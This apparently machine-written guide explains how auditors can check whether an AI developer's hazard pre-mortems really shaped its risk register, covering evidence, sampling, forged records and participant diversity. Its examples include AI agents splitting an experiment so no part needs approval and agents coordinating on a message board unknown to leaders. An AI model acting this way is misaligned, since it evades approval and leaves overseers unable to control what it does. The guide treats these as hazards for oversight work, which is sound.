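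The auditor also compares the wording of the entry with that of the sheet it came from. If the sheet describes agents that split up an experiment to avoid approval, and the entry reads "insufficient oversight of agent activity", the entry no longer describes the hazard, even though its recorded source is correct.

Recording a hazard's origin correctly matters because the origin of an idea affects how people treat it, even though it doesn't change whether the hazard is real. *Better Brainstorming* (Landis, Jerris and Braswell, 2008) describes a 2004 study by Asare and Wright in which financial auditors who used a checklist judged a risk factor on it to be less serious than auditors without the checklist did. This is probably because people take their own ideas more seriously than ideas they are given. If the same is true of AI hazards, someone may need to argue for entries taken from a published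 catalogue, and the company has to know which entries those are.

In the forward test, the auditor starts from the session record and looks for the disposition of each idea, meaning what the company decided about it and why. The auditor should begin with the individual sheets, because ideas can be lost before the list is compiled. A writer may decide not to read one out, or a sorter may merge it under too broad a heading. In the invented pre-mortem, 60 ideas became 38, so the auditor first checks that the 26 unmatched ideas and those in the 12 merged groups add up to 60. The auditor then reads each group to check whether the same response would deal with every idea in it.

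A backward test misses ideas that never became entries, while a forward test misses entries with made-up origins because it doesn't start from the entries. Both tests also miss ideas that people never wrote down.

### Which evidence counts for most

A company can usually offer several kinds of evidence about the same session. The list below ranks them from weakest to strongest by how well they show that the session shaped the register.

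1. **Policy text** shows what the company meant to do. The auditor needs it as a criterion, but it is no evidence that anyone followed it.
2. **Minutes** give one person's account, usually from after the meeting. If the writer is reliable, they show that the meeting took place and who came.
3. **Time-stamped individual notes** come from several people who did not yet know what the group would conclude. They show what ideas were available, though not that anyone read them.
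4. **Register versions from before and after** show the change itself. They don't show what caused it.
5. **Separate interviews** can supply the cause, because participants can explain why the risk office accepted one idea and dropped another. They may also remember ideas that never reached paper.
6. **Direct observation** lets the auditor see whether people write in silence and what the leader does with an awkward idea. Like the reviewers in earthquake studies, an observer can also object while there is time to fix something.
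7. **A fresh session run by the auditor** takes the questions and the record out of the company's hands. People who know the deployment but missed the original session hold a new pre-mortem on the same plan, and the auditor compares their ideas with the register.

The order is only a rule of thumb. Some auditors would rank any document above anyone's memory, and a vague interview is certainly weaker evidence than two good versions of the register. The most persuasive evidence is agreement between sources that different people control. For example, an idea might be missing from Monday's register, appear on a participant's sheet on Tuesday, and be in the register by Friday, and the engineer who wrote the entry might bring it up unprompted when the auditor interviews them.

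New ideas are normal in a second session and do not show that the first was careless. By the rough estimate from the invented pre-mortem, the next idea from a similar person had about a 43% chance of being new. An auditor who finds no overlap at all, however, should ask where the original list came from. If that estimate held and each idea were independent of the others, the chance that ten ideas from the second session would include none of the original 38 would be well under one in a thousand. Ideas aren't independent, so nobody should quote that figure. The new group has also lived through the months since the launch, so the auditor should disregard any idea that only became obvious afterwards.

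### What became of the 38 ideas

The invented developer's risk office recorded these dispositions.

| Disposition | Ideas | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Already covered | 9 | Whether the existing entry's response would deal with this harm |
| New entry | 6 | Whether the entry still describes the hazard on the sheet, and was missing before |
| Changed entry | 4 | Whether the change affects the assessment or response, or only the wording |
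| Rejected with a reason | 12 | Whether the reason is true and answers the idea |
| Rejected without a reason | 7 | Who decided, and whether any earlier document explains it |

Ten ideas, about a quarter, changed the register. The risk office rejected 19, or half. That is not alarming, because a session that asks people for their wildest reasons for failure should produce some bad ones, and a risk office that accepted every idea probably would not have reviewed them closely.

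The nine ideas marked "already covered" deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because the label reassures people and ends discussion. Suppose the risk office gave the lost weekend this label, citing an entry called "emergency shutdown". That entry concerns whether the stop command reaches every agent, and the response is to test the command each month. The command could pass every test and the engineer would still wait until Monday, because the plan doesn't say who may throw away six weeks of work. The disposition is therefore unsound, meaning that the facts do not support it. The auditor can discover this by asking whether the existing response would have prevented the events described on the sheet.

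The seven unexplained rejections are easier to judge. If company policy requires a reason for every decision, the auditor can report seven breaches without assessing the ideas. If it doesn't, the auditor can still report that nobody can check seven of the 19 rejections. But a missing reason does not show that an idea was good or that someone suppressed it. Whoever filled in the spreadsheet may have left the reason out to save time. The auditor should ask for the reasons now and label the answers as explanations given a year later, since they are not evidence of what anyone thought at the time.

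### Checking a sample

Checking one disposition properly can take hours, because the auditor has to read the sheet and the entry and then talk to the people who know whether the reason is true. An auditor who doesn't have time to check all 38 can check a random sample.

Suppose four of the 38 dispositions are unsound and the auditor examines 16. That leaves 22 outside the sample. The chance that a given unsound disposition is among those 22 is 22/38. If it is, 21 of the remaining 37 places are outside the sample, so the chance that the next one also escapes is 21/37, and so on:

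(22/38) × (21/37) × (20/36) × (19/35) ≈ 0.099

The sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the four unsound dispositions. The chance would be 82% if there were three, 67% if there were two, and 42% if there were one.

If the auditor finds nothing wrong in the sample, the result supports only a narrow conclusion. If four or more of the 38 dispositions were unsound, a sample of 16 would miss them all at most about one time in ten. This does not mean there is a 90% chance that all 38 are sound. The sample would miss a single unsound disposition more often than not, and that disposition might concern the worst hazard on the list. The sample also can't show whether the twelve people thought hard or missed something.

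The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every unsound disposition they see. An auditor who recognised only half of them would catch at least one of the four about 62% of the time. A wrong reason from a confident specialist is the kind of error a generalist would miss, so paying an expert to help with 16 checks may be better than doing more checks.

If the auditor finds one unsound disposition among the 16 checked, extrapolating to all 38 would be a mistake. One in 16 suggests two or three in 38, but the true number could easily be one or six. Only 22 are left, so it is sensible to check them all. One mistake also doesn't make the session a ritual, since a risk office that considered 38 ideas and got one wrong has still used the technique.

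The auditor has to draw the sample, and only after the company has handed over the record, because staff who know which 16 ideas the auditor will examine can repair those. The seven unexplained rejections are easy to identify, so they don't need sampling. An auditor could examine all seven and choose 13 of the other 31 at random. Even if all four unsound dispositions were among the 31, the auditor would have a 90% chance of including at least one.

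Sampling saves more work when there are more ideas. Across ten sessions with 380 ideas, 40 of them with unsound dispositions, about 20 checks would give the same 90% chance of finding at least one unsound disposition. For a single session, an auditor with a week to spare might do better to check every idea.

### What inspectors found in financial audits

Financial auditing is the closest precedent, though there the auditors must hold the session themselves. Since the early 2000s, American standards have required the team auditing a company's accounts to brainstorm how its managers could commit and conceal fraud. The D & O Diary's *PCAOB Says Auditors Should Sharpen Fraud Detection* (2007) explains that auditors imagine themselves as fraudsters, then design tests to see whether any of the imagined frauds is happening.

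The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, inspects samples of their work. In January 2007 it released a report on how they were dealing with fraud. According to the announcement (PCAOB, 2007), the report draws on important or recurring observations from inspections and does not name any firm.

McIntyre (2007), in *PCAOB Report*, reproduces the findings on brainstorming. Some audit teams were "unable to demonstrate that brainstorming sessions were held". Others held the session after finishing planning and starting their main tests. In some audits, key team members did not attend.

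Inspectors could make these findings because the standard specified when to hold the session and who had to be there, rather than only telling auditors to consider fraud carefully. Under the wording then in force, which the PCAOB keeps on its website, the discussion was to take place before or during the gathering of information, and the auditor with final responsibility was to take part.

The inspectors worded their finding about missing sessions carefully. A team with no record of a session may have held one without writing it down, or may never have held one. Landis and colleagues, summarising the report a year later, write that some audits "did not include a brainstorming session", which is a stronger claim than the inspectors made. Anyone auditing an AI developer should keep to the inspectors' more cautious wording, since some people deliberately keep no notes of candid pre-mortems.

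The D & O Diary complained that the PCAOB's report gave no counts or percentages and did not say whether fraud later turned up in any of the audits it criticised. Readers therefore cannot tell how common the failures were, or whether late or missing sessions did any harm.

The inspectors also followed risks forward and found teams that had identified signs of possible fraud but had not responded properly to them, and teams that often recorded their thinking about fraud by ticking off a standard checklist. Landis and colleagues describe a memo that makes such a search possible. One international firm writes it after each session, listing the participants, the risks, the reasons for rating each one as more or less likely, and the planned tests. PCAOB inspectors use it to guide their questions about what the team did next. As described, the memo has no place for ideas that the team dropped,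 so an inspector could follow the accepted risks but would not know what else people had suggested.

Brainstorming sessions can produce ideas worth following. In an experiment reported in *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment* (Carpenter, 2007), auditors worked alone and then brainstormed as teams. The teams produced fewer ideas overall but more good ones, including some that came up only during the session. Afterwards they rated the risk of fraud higher than their members had individually, especially when fraud was present.

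Part of the improvement might come from looking at the same case twice. The higher ratings could also reflect groups' tendency to strengthen what their members already believe, which Landis and colleagues mention as a hazard of audit discussions. But that tendency alone would not easily explain why ratings rose most when there was fraud to find. The smaller number of ideas is just as relevant to an AI auditor, because it suggests that some ideas people had alone never reached the group's list. That supports starting the forward test from individual notes.

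Three years later, Brazel, Carpenter and Jenkins (2010), in *Auditors’ Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud*, examined whether real brainstorming sessions affected later work. They surveyed auditors about 179 audits and developed a measure of the quality of each session. Quality varied considerably. After better sessions, a team's rating of the fraud risk was more closely tied to how much it tested for fraud. NC State's *Study Finds Brainstorming Rules Can Lead to Real-World Success in Business Settings* (2010) quotes Brazel as saying that teams that did not follow good practice would "identify risk and then take no pursuant action".

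Brazel's university also reports that the researchers identified 21 good practices, such as including specialists and being open to everyone's input, and that the benefits appeared once a team followed about ten or eleven of them. It would be unwise for an AI auditor to use that number as a pass mark, because the researchers also found that a leader with well-known preconceptions could cancel the benefit however many practices the team followed, and a tally of practices would not show this.

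The survey relied on auditors' reports of their own sessions, and someone who remembers a session as excellent may also overstate the testing that followed. *An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming* offers some experimental support. It reports that when researchers gave partners guidance on leading real sessions, the partners' teams identified more fraud risks, including more new ones, and changed some of their responses. *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (2010), a much larger study with 2,614 auditors, has been retracted, so its apparent finding that open discussion produced the fewest ideas should not count as evidence.

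Fraud brainstorming is easier to judge than a search for unprecedented AI hazards. Fraud has a long history, so experts can say what a good idea looks like, and the team soon tests the accounts that worried it. The inspection method carries over best. The PCAOB's inspectors could check whether a session took place, when, and with whom, then trace what the team had identified into later work, without having to decide whether the company was committing fraud.

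### The access these tests need

An auditor can compare versions of a register only if the company hands them over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much an auditor can see and therefore in how confident readers should be in the result.

| Level | Typical length | Access that would help to trace ideas | What the auditor could still miss |
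|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Written statements by the company, interviews with key staff, a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Records of decisions, interviews across several departments, details of past incidents | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years | Any process or decision, internal messages about safety, major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception |
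| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper's levels match the ranking of evidence fairly well, although it does not discuss hazard workshops. Policies and perhaps minutes would be available at Level 1. Individual notes, old versions of the register and separate interviews belong at Level 2. Routinely watching sessions fits Level 3, where auditors follow decisions as managers make them, although a company could invite an observer at a lower level. A fresh session needs the original plan and a dozen people for half a day, which a willing company could provide at Level 2.

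Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At Level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so they probably could not trace the 38 ideas and would have to rely on the company's list of what was done with each one.

The authors estimate, with great uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year, and the authors did not consider either feasible when they wrote. These estimates cover an audit of a company's safety and security as a whole. Tracing one session would be a small part of the cost, and most of that part would go to interviews.

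An auditor with good access may still examine the wrong session. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit establishes that a company's most visible system is under control but misses a riskier one. The same thing happens if a developer shows the auditor its best pre-mortem, which covers a customer product, but never held one for the agents it runs internally. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of all deployments and choose which to examine.

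A company may refuse to hand over session notes. Brundage and colleagues say that the auditor should then draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, unless the company has an adequate justification. That seems fair when the notes exist. If the participants never made any, the auditor can report a lack of evidence but cannot treat it as a refusal.

Internal auditors can get around some of these difficulties. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a function meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. The paper sorts that information into structural (such as policies), procedural (internal reports), operational (staff interviews and incident records) and technical (logs and code). Tracing ideas mostly requires the first three. Auditors need technical access mainly to see when someone created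 or edited a file. This information is less sensitive than a model's code, so a company has less excuse for withholding it.

Gomez and colleagues judge governance audits to be cheaper than model tests and less disruptive to launches. They also expect the findings to stay valid for longer, because committees and reporting lines rarely change. Findings about a hazard register would go out of date sooner, because the register should change with each new deployment. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model release about every 110 days, so about three releases would pass between annual audits. They suggest having a chief audit executive inside the company work with outside specialists, which could help. The executive could check dispositions after every launch, and the specialists could recheck a sample once a year.

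On whether anyone has done this at an AI developer, Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was "little evidence" of assurance covering company-wide governance or compliance with a company's safety framework. Developers were commissioning outside tests of particular capabilities and obtaining security certificates. The published reviews described above did not examine a session either. SaferAI scored only companies' promises, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack studied the agents' actions.

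### Records made for the auditor

Companies that know what auditors look for can fake the evidence. Within a minute, a language model could write twelve sheets in twelve styles, 38 ideas, and a plausible reason for every rejection. The result might look better than the record of a real session, in which some of the handwriting is illegible and seven reasons are missing.

The wrong person can produce the evidence even when no one is dishonest. In *Auditors' Responsibilities with Respect to Fraud*, Apostolou and Crumbley (2008) mention hearing of an outside auditor who asked an employee of the company under audit to fill in the auditor's checklist. The story is hearsay, but a busy AI auditor could easily do something similar by sending a developer a form with boxes for "ideas", "dispositions" and "reasons", and receive answers written to fit the form.

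System timestamps make backdating harder. A document system usually logs when someone creates or changes a file, so twelve sheets that all appeared the night before the audit would stand out. Handwritten sheets have no log, but staff can photograph them when the session ends and compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the photographs. If they send only the code to the auditor that day, the auditor can later check that the photographs haven't changed.

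This takes almost no effort for one session. Protecting every log in the company against tampering is a far bigger job, so it belongs to Level 4. But a timestamp proves only when a file existed, so a company could fabricate its sheets before the launch and still have perfect timestamps. People who know that the system keeps every draft may also leave out ideas that would embarrass their manager.

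Unannounced observation is harder to prepare for. The auditor gets access to the meeting calendar and turns up at a few sessions. If a company holds ten sessions a year, three of them for show, and the auditor attends two at random, there is a 53% chance that at least one is a session the company meant to stage. The auditor may still not notice, since the leader may run it properly with an auditor in the room. Observation shows that staff know how to hold a session, but only suggests that they do so when nobody is watching. The company must also let the auditor hear unreleased plans at short notice, and participants may say less in front of an outsider.

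Interviews test a forged record at its weakest point, because participants have to describe a meeting that didn't happen. The auditor sees participants separately and asks questions that the written record doesn't answer, such as what they wrote but decided not to read out, or which idea took longest to sort. Honest people will give incomplete and slightly inconsistent answers, so an auditor should worry more about twelve identical accounts than about a few contradictions.

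One participant can also be enough to expose a forgery. If each of twelve participants had an independent 10% chance of telling the auditor that the session never took place, the chance that at least one would do so is about 72%. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because people who fear for their jobs tend to keep quiet together. The auditor therefore has to be able to protect what participants say, and the company has to make each of them available for about an hour. Interviews also become less useful with delay, since even an honest participant may remember little about the session after a year.

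The tests work better in combination, because a forger has to make the sheets, file logs, register versions and memories of twelve participants agree. A real pre-mortem takes twelve people half a day, or six working days in total, and a forgery that could pass all these tests might take longer. A company that only wants to save time would therefore do better to hold the session. But a forgery is still worth the time to a company that wants to avoid having a particular hazard in writing before a launch.

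Auditors can also publish their rules while keeping their choices secret. For the audit to be fair, companies need to know in advance which records to keep, but they don't need to know which session the auditor will pick, which 16 ideas will be in the sample, or whether the auditor will gather a dozen of their engineers that year and tell them that the deployment has failed.

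## Checking the diversity of participants

An auditor who repeats a pre-mortem with a dozen different engineers may hear much the same ideas again, because engineers at the same company tend to have similar training, read the same internal reports and want the same launch to succeed. Companies usually offer an attendance list as evidence that a session drew on a range of people, but the list shows only who attended. The auditor also needs to know what each person added that the others would not have, and whether anyone used it.

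### Ways in which participants can differ

Participants' disciplines affect what they notice, because a security engineer and an economist have learned to look for different causes. Roles matter even among people with the same training. Someone who designs agents knows how they should behave, while someone who monitors them at night knows which alarms staff ignore. People who work for another employer have less to lose if the launch is delayed and may have seen a similar plan fail elsewhere.

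Participants also differ in their exposure to harm. The experts in MIT's Delphi study judged that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them. A session that includes only developers leaves out the groups those experts considered most vulnerable. Ziosi and colleagues describe open-ended risk identification as drawing on stakeholders as well as experts.

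People who differ in age, gender, nationality or other demographics can experience the same product differently. An older person who gets scam calls might realize sooner than a young engineer that scammers could use a model that imitates voices.

Finally, people have different sources of information, even when they have the same job and degree. This difference explains why some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board when leaders did not. Counting disciplines or nationalities would not have revealed it.

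Which differences between participants matter depends on the deployment. For the hypothetical research agents, which only the developer's own staff will use, role and sources of information probably matter most. For a chatbot with millions of users, leaving out the public would be a much bigger omission.

### What studies of teams found

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. It measured the link between the two using correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

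| Kind of diversity | Mostly measured by | Average correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Job-related | Function, length of service | 0.042 |
| Cognitive | Level and subject of education | 0.020 |
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 |

All three correlations are positive but tiny. Even the largest would account for less than 0.2% of the variation in teams' performance. The differences between the three kinds of diversity were also very small. However, an earlier review, *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes*, found that task-related diversity helped teams while demographic diversity had no significant effect.

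The most relevant results for hazard workshops concern creativity and innovation. Wallrich and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.056 between diversity and these outcomes, compared with 0.020 for other outcomes. The difference came from job-related and cognitive diversity, which gives some support for inviting people from several disciplines, but the effect is still small. They found no significant difference in the effect of diversity between tasks that needed many different ideas and tasks where the team had to settle on one, though few studies described their tasks clearly enough to compare.

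Nearly half of the results concerned management teams, whose performance was often measured by company profits, a poor guide to whether a team would notice a new hazard. A diploma also doesn't show how someone thinks, so "cognitive diversity" in these studies only roughly approximates what a workshop needs.

The correlations also vary widely around the averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between about −0.17 and 0.22, so diversity sometimes goes with noticeably worse performance. One possible reason is that people in mixed teams sort their colleagues into "us" and "them". *It's about the process, not the product*, which combined 406 results from 38,304 teams, found more of this sorting in demographically diverse teams. So an auditor can't infer from a varied attendance list that a session went well. As Wallrich and colleagues point out, the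 moral and legal case for equal opportunities does not depend on these correlations.

### The Hong and Page theorem

Some people make the much bolder claim that diverse groups outperform groups of the most able people, often relying on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, people take turns looking for the best solution to a problem. Each person has a fixed method for improving a solution and uses it until it no longer helps, and then someone else takes over. Nobody can always reach the best solution alone, but whenever one person gets stuck short of it, somebody in the population can make progress. Hong and Page proved that under these conditions a large enough random group will do better than an equally large group of the best individuals, provided the best individuals are chosen from a large enough population.

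The theorem holds because a large enough population contains many people with exactly the same method. The best individuals then all use the same method, so they get stuck in the same places. The random group is large enough to include every method, so it never gets stuck. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the result follows almost directly from the assumptions and reveals little about real teams. Her objection seems right. The theorem illustrates why twelve identical experts are hardly better than one, but a company can't cite it as proof that a varied group will beat a skilled one.

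The model also assumes that problem-solvers agree which of two solutions is better, but people looking for hazards have no such agreed measure. It further assumes that somebody can always make progress. In a search for hazards, this would mean that somebody can always spot the missing one, which is false when nobody has conceived of it.

### Knowledge that only one person has

Including someone with relevant knowledge doesn't ensure that the group will use it. In Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, groups of four students decided which of three invented candidates would make the best student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each of the others had four. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A.

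For 38 other groups, the researchers divided up the information. Each student read only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones. Together, the four students still had all the information, and the instructions had warned them that their information might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile, because people can identify the best choice only by combining what they know separately.

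The students' discussions mostly reinforced what they already believed. Afterwards, they remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of the students had known beforehand. All seven groups that chose A included at least two people who favoured him from the start. Seven groups are too few to support a rule, but a company might still benefit from inviting two people from an unfamiliar field instead of one.

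Later experiments confirmed the bias. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies and found that groups spent much more time on information everyone had than on information only one member had (a correlation of 0.69). Yet groups tended to perform better when members shared information that only they had (a correlation of 0.50). Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much of this unshared information the group discussed.

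Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared more when their members were alike (0.22), so the teams with the most to gain from sharing tended to share less. Teams shared more when they had instructions or a format that made everyone take part (0.41).

Familiarity among participants can also help. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify a suspect. Groups in which at least two people knew each other did best when the clues were divided among members, though groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. An outsider who first meets the team at the workshop may therefore contribute less than one who has already spent a day with them.

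Participants in these experiments chose among given options, whereas participants in a hazard workshop have to produce the options. Silent writing avoids part of the problem, because people write their ideas down before the group can talk about something else. But the bias could return when the group discusses which ideas matter, because an idea that only one person wrote down has fewer people ready to explain it than an idea that several people wrote down.

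### How many independent views twelve people provide

When people estimate a number, such as the probability of an accident, averaging their answers cancels out some of their errors. It cancels less if they all make the same mistakes. If *n* people are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent people:

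n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure how widely errors spread. If people's errors are independent, the variance of their average is one person's variance divided by *n*. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the group does only as well as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people.

For twelve people and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5) = 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 12 / 2.1, or about 5.7. If the correlation stays at 0.5, doubling the group to 24 raises the result only from 1.8 to 1.9, and adding more people can never raise it above 2.

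Changing who the twelve participants are helps much more. Suppose six come from the project and six from elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between them. The average correlation across all 66 pairs is then about 0.28, and the twelve count as about 2.9 independent experts. Nobody knows these correlations for an unprecedented hazard, because measuring the participants' errors requires knowing the right answers. An auditor can use the formula to explain why a long attendance list may add little, but should not report a figure such as "2.9 experts".

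The formula applies only to averaged estimates, so it is just an analogy when the goal is to find ideas. Adding a person with poor ideas doesn't remove good ones from the list, whereas adding a poor estimate can make an average worse. One well-placed person can also matter far more than the formula suggests. If each of twelve people independently has a 5% chance of thinking of a certain hazard, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them will. A single person whose job gives them a 50% chance would do slightly better than all twelve.

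### The invitation list and the room

The auditor should first compare the invitation list, which shows whom the company wanted to hear from, with the attendance record. Suppose the invented developer invited 16 people to its pre-mortem and got the following results.

| Group | Invited | Attended | Ideas on their sheets | Register changes based on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project engineers and researchers | 7 | 7 | 41 | 9 |
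| Project managers | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Security staff | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Night operations staff | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Lawyers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Outside specialists | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 13, although only ten ideas changed the register, because a merged idea counts once for each group that contributed to it.

All four people who missed the session came from outside the project. Project staff made up 56% of those invited but 75% of those who attended, and they wrote 82% of the ideas. This may not have been deliberate, since people are more likely to make time for their own project. But the invitation list alone would not support a later claim by the company that it consulted outside specialists. The auditor should find out why each absentee missed the session, and whether anyone offered them another date or asked for their ideas in writing.

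The auditor also needs to know who chose the participants. A project manager who picks all 16 can leave out a known critic without giving a reason. The risk office could instead choose some of them, or the company could draw names at random from everyone who works with the agents. Whoever chooses should write down beforehand what knowledge the session needs. Each requirement should be specific enough for an auditor to check, such as "someone who has watched the agents overnight" rather than "a diverse group".

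Conflicts of interest need a separate check. An employee may have a bonus that depends on the launch, and an outside specialist may hope for another contract. Excluding everyone with a conflict would often leave nobody who understands the system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that people with both deep knowledge of a field and enough understanding of AI development are especially rare. A workable rule is that participants declare their interests before the session and nobody with a strong interest in the launch decides alone which ideas to reject.

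Companies can also separate colleagues during the discussion so that they don't reinforce one another's views. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop whose organisers put people from the same organisation into different groups. They kept the groups small because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. The workshop collected probability estimates, but a pre-mortem leader could do the same, for example by dividing twelve people into three groups of four after the silent writing.

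### Whose ideas reached the register

The operations worker, the only participant who had worked a night shift, wrote four ideas, and none of them changed the register. About a quarter of all the ideas led to a change, so four ideas chosen at random would all leave the register unchanged about 28% of the time. The result is a reason for the auditor to read the four ideas, but it is not a finding against the company. One of the ideas, the lost weekend, describes a problem that no one else in the room had experienced, and the risk office had wrongly marked it as already covered.

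Counting ideas can also understate a participant's contribution. The lawyer wrote only two, but one led to a change in the register and may be worth more than ten variations on a software fault. If companies learn that auditors reward equal numbers of ideas, leaders will ask quiet participants to fill their sheets.

A better check is to compare ideas that several people wrote with ideas that only one person wrote. Suppose seven of the 12 merged ideas changed the register, but only three of the 26 unmatched ones did. The risk office might have good grounds for this, since several people independently fearing the same thing is some evidence that it matters. It might also have dismissed ideas because they were unfamiliar, much as the students overlooked A's good points. The auditor can tell which happened by reading the reasons for rejection, and shouldn't accept "nobody else raised this" as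 a reason to think that a hazard isn't real.

Where people contributed little, the auditor can ask whether they had nothing to add, lacked information or did not dare to disagree.

### When outsiders cannot see enough

Confidentiality can make an outsider's participation almost no use. Suppose the two outside specialists had attended but received only a two-page summary that left out the agents' shared notebook. They could not have described how hundreds of agents might rely on the same wrong note. The company could still have reported that independent specialists had reviewed the deployment and raised no such concern.

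To look for hazards in a deployment, outsiders need to know what the agents can access, how they communicate, who approves their work and who can stop them. They seldom need the model's code. A company can protect its legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses, by describing the deployment without product names or technical details, or by letting outsiders read the full plan in a supervised room without taking copies.

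Outsiders will often need to sign a confidentiality agreement. The company should arrange this weeks before the session, because a specialist whose paperwork is late will miss it. The agreement should also let specialists speak freely to the auditor. They are best placed to say whether the summary was inadequate, and without this permission they would breach the agreement by saying so.

The most useful record is a list of what outsiders asked to see and which of those requests the company refused. An auditor with greater access can examine the withheld documents and judge whether they would have mattered. If the outsiders asked for nothing, the auditor should find out whether they understood the system well enough to know what to ask for.

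Confidentiality also protects participants from their employer. Staff may write more freely if their managers can't tell who wrote each sheet, but the auditor needs to know. The risk office can put a code on each sheet and give the key only to the auditor. In a group of twelve, though, a manager may still recognise the handwriting or guess the writer from the content, such as a comment about night shifts.

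### Language models as participants

A company that can't find a specialist may ask a language model to stand in for one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that simulated experts could supplement or even replace human ones. Some workshop participants were concerned that the method was new and lacked evidence of validity, though there was also strong interest in testing it. The paper recommends using simulated experts in a structured process such as Delphi. It discusses using them to estimate risks, so it does not establish that a model can find hazards people have missed.

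Several models can miss the same hazard. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 60 scenarios with readings from safety sensors. The models were almost perfect when one sensor exceeded its limit. When several readings were raised at once but each stayed below its limit, none of the models gave a precautionary warning, so asking all five would not have corrected the error. In the divided experiment, too, each part is small enough to pass and the danger lies in the combination. Some of the models were already old in 2026, so newer ones may do better.

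*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models consistently rated cybersecurity risks lower than human participants did. The human ratings may also have been wrong, but when five models all differ from people in the same direction, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct.

Both studies tested how models assess risks presented to them, so neither shows whether models add new hazards to a list or make lists more alike. Models could do both. Suppose the invented developer asks a model for ideas in twelve separate runs and gets 60, which merge into only 15. Ten of these are already among the 38 from the pre-mortem, and five are new. The new ideas are useful, but the model's ideas were much less varied than those of the twelve people. If every other developer asks the same model, they may all add the same five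 ideas, which would make their registers more alike.

The developer can measure this itself, as long as people write their own lists before they see the model's. If twelve participants all consult the same assistant while writing, their lists will look like they came from twelve sources but may just reword one model's ideas. The auditor should ask each participant whether they used a model, and the developer should keep a record of the model's version, the instructions it was given and its full output.

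An auditor should count a language model as a source of ideas, like a published catalogue, not as a participant. Giving one model twelve job titles doesn't produce twelve experts. If the errors in its twelve answers had a correlation of 0.9, averaging them would be about as accurate as averaging 1.1 independent answers. Using a different company's model might help a little, especially when the session concerns agents built on the developer's own model, since a model may miss the same problems as agents that share its training.

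A model's ideas should still go through the same process as everyone else's. If one of the five new ideas describes a real hazard, the register should list the hazard and name the model as its source. But the model cannot replace the operations worker, because nobody had written down what happened on the night shift and the model had no other way to learn it.

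## Checking for dissent

The operations worker in the invented pre-mortem might have contributed little because she disagreed with the group and kept quiet. Dissent is a participant's stated disagreement with the group's view of a hazard. If a session record contains no dissent, everyone may have agreed, people may have been afraid to object, or the minute-taker may have left out an objection.

### From a private doubt to an answer

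Disagreement can help a company only if someone disagrees, says so, gets the objection recorded and receives an answer. The process can fail at any of these steps.

Suppose in the invented pre-mortem, the project manager says checking the agents' combined activity will deal with the divided experiment, and the group is ready to treat the hazard as minor. The security specialist has doubts, because the check will run once a day and the agents could finish a dangerous experiment in an hour.

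The specialist may say nothing because the manager is senior and ten colleagues look satisfied. If the specialist does object, the minutes may record only that "the group discussed monitoring". Even if the minutes include the objection, the risk office may reply that the check works, which the specialist never denied. Much like the students in the hidden-profile experiments, a participant who doesn't know how often the check runs has no reason to disagree.

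An easy way to detect unspoken disagreement is to have everyone rate the hazard privately before and after the discussion. If the private ratings range from low to high but the minutes record agreement, someone probably held back. Converging ratings don't by themselves show that anyone was persuaded, which is also true of Delphi panels.

### Appointing a critic

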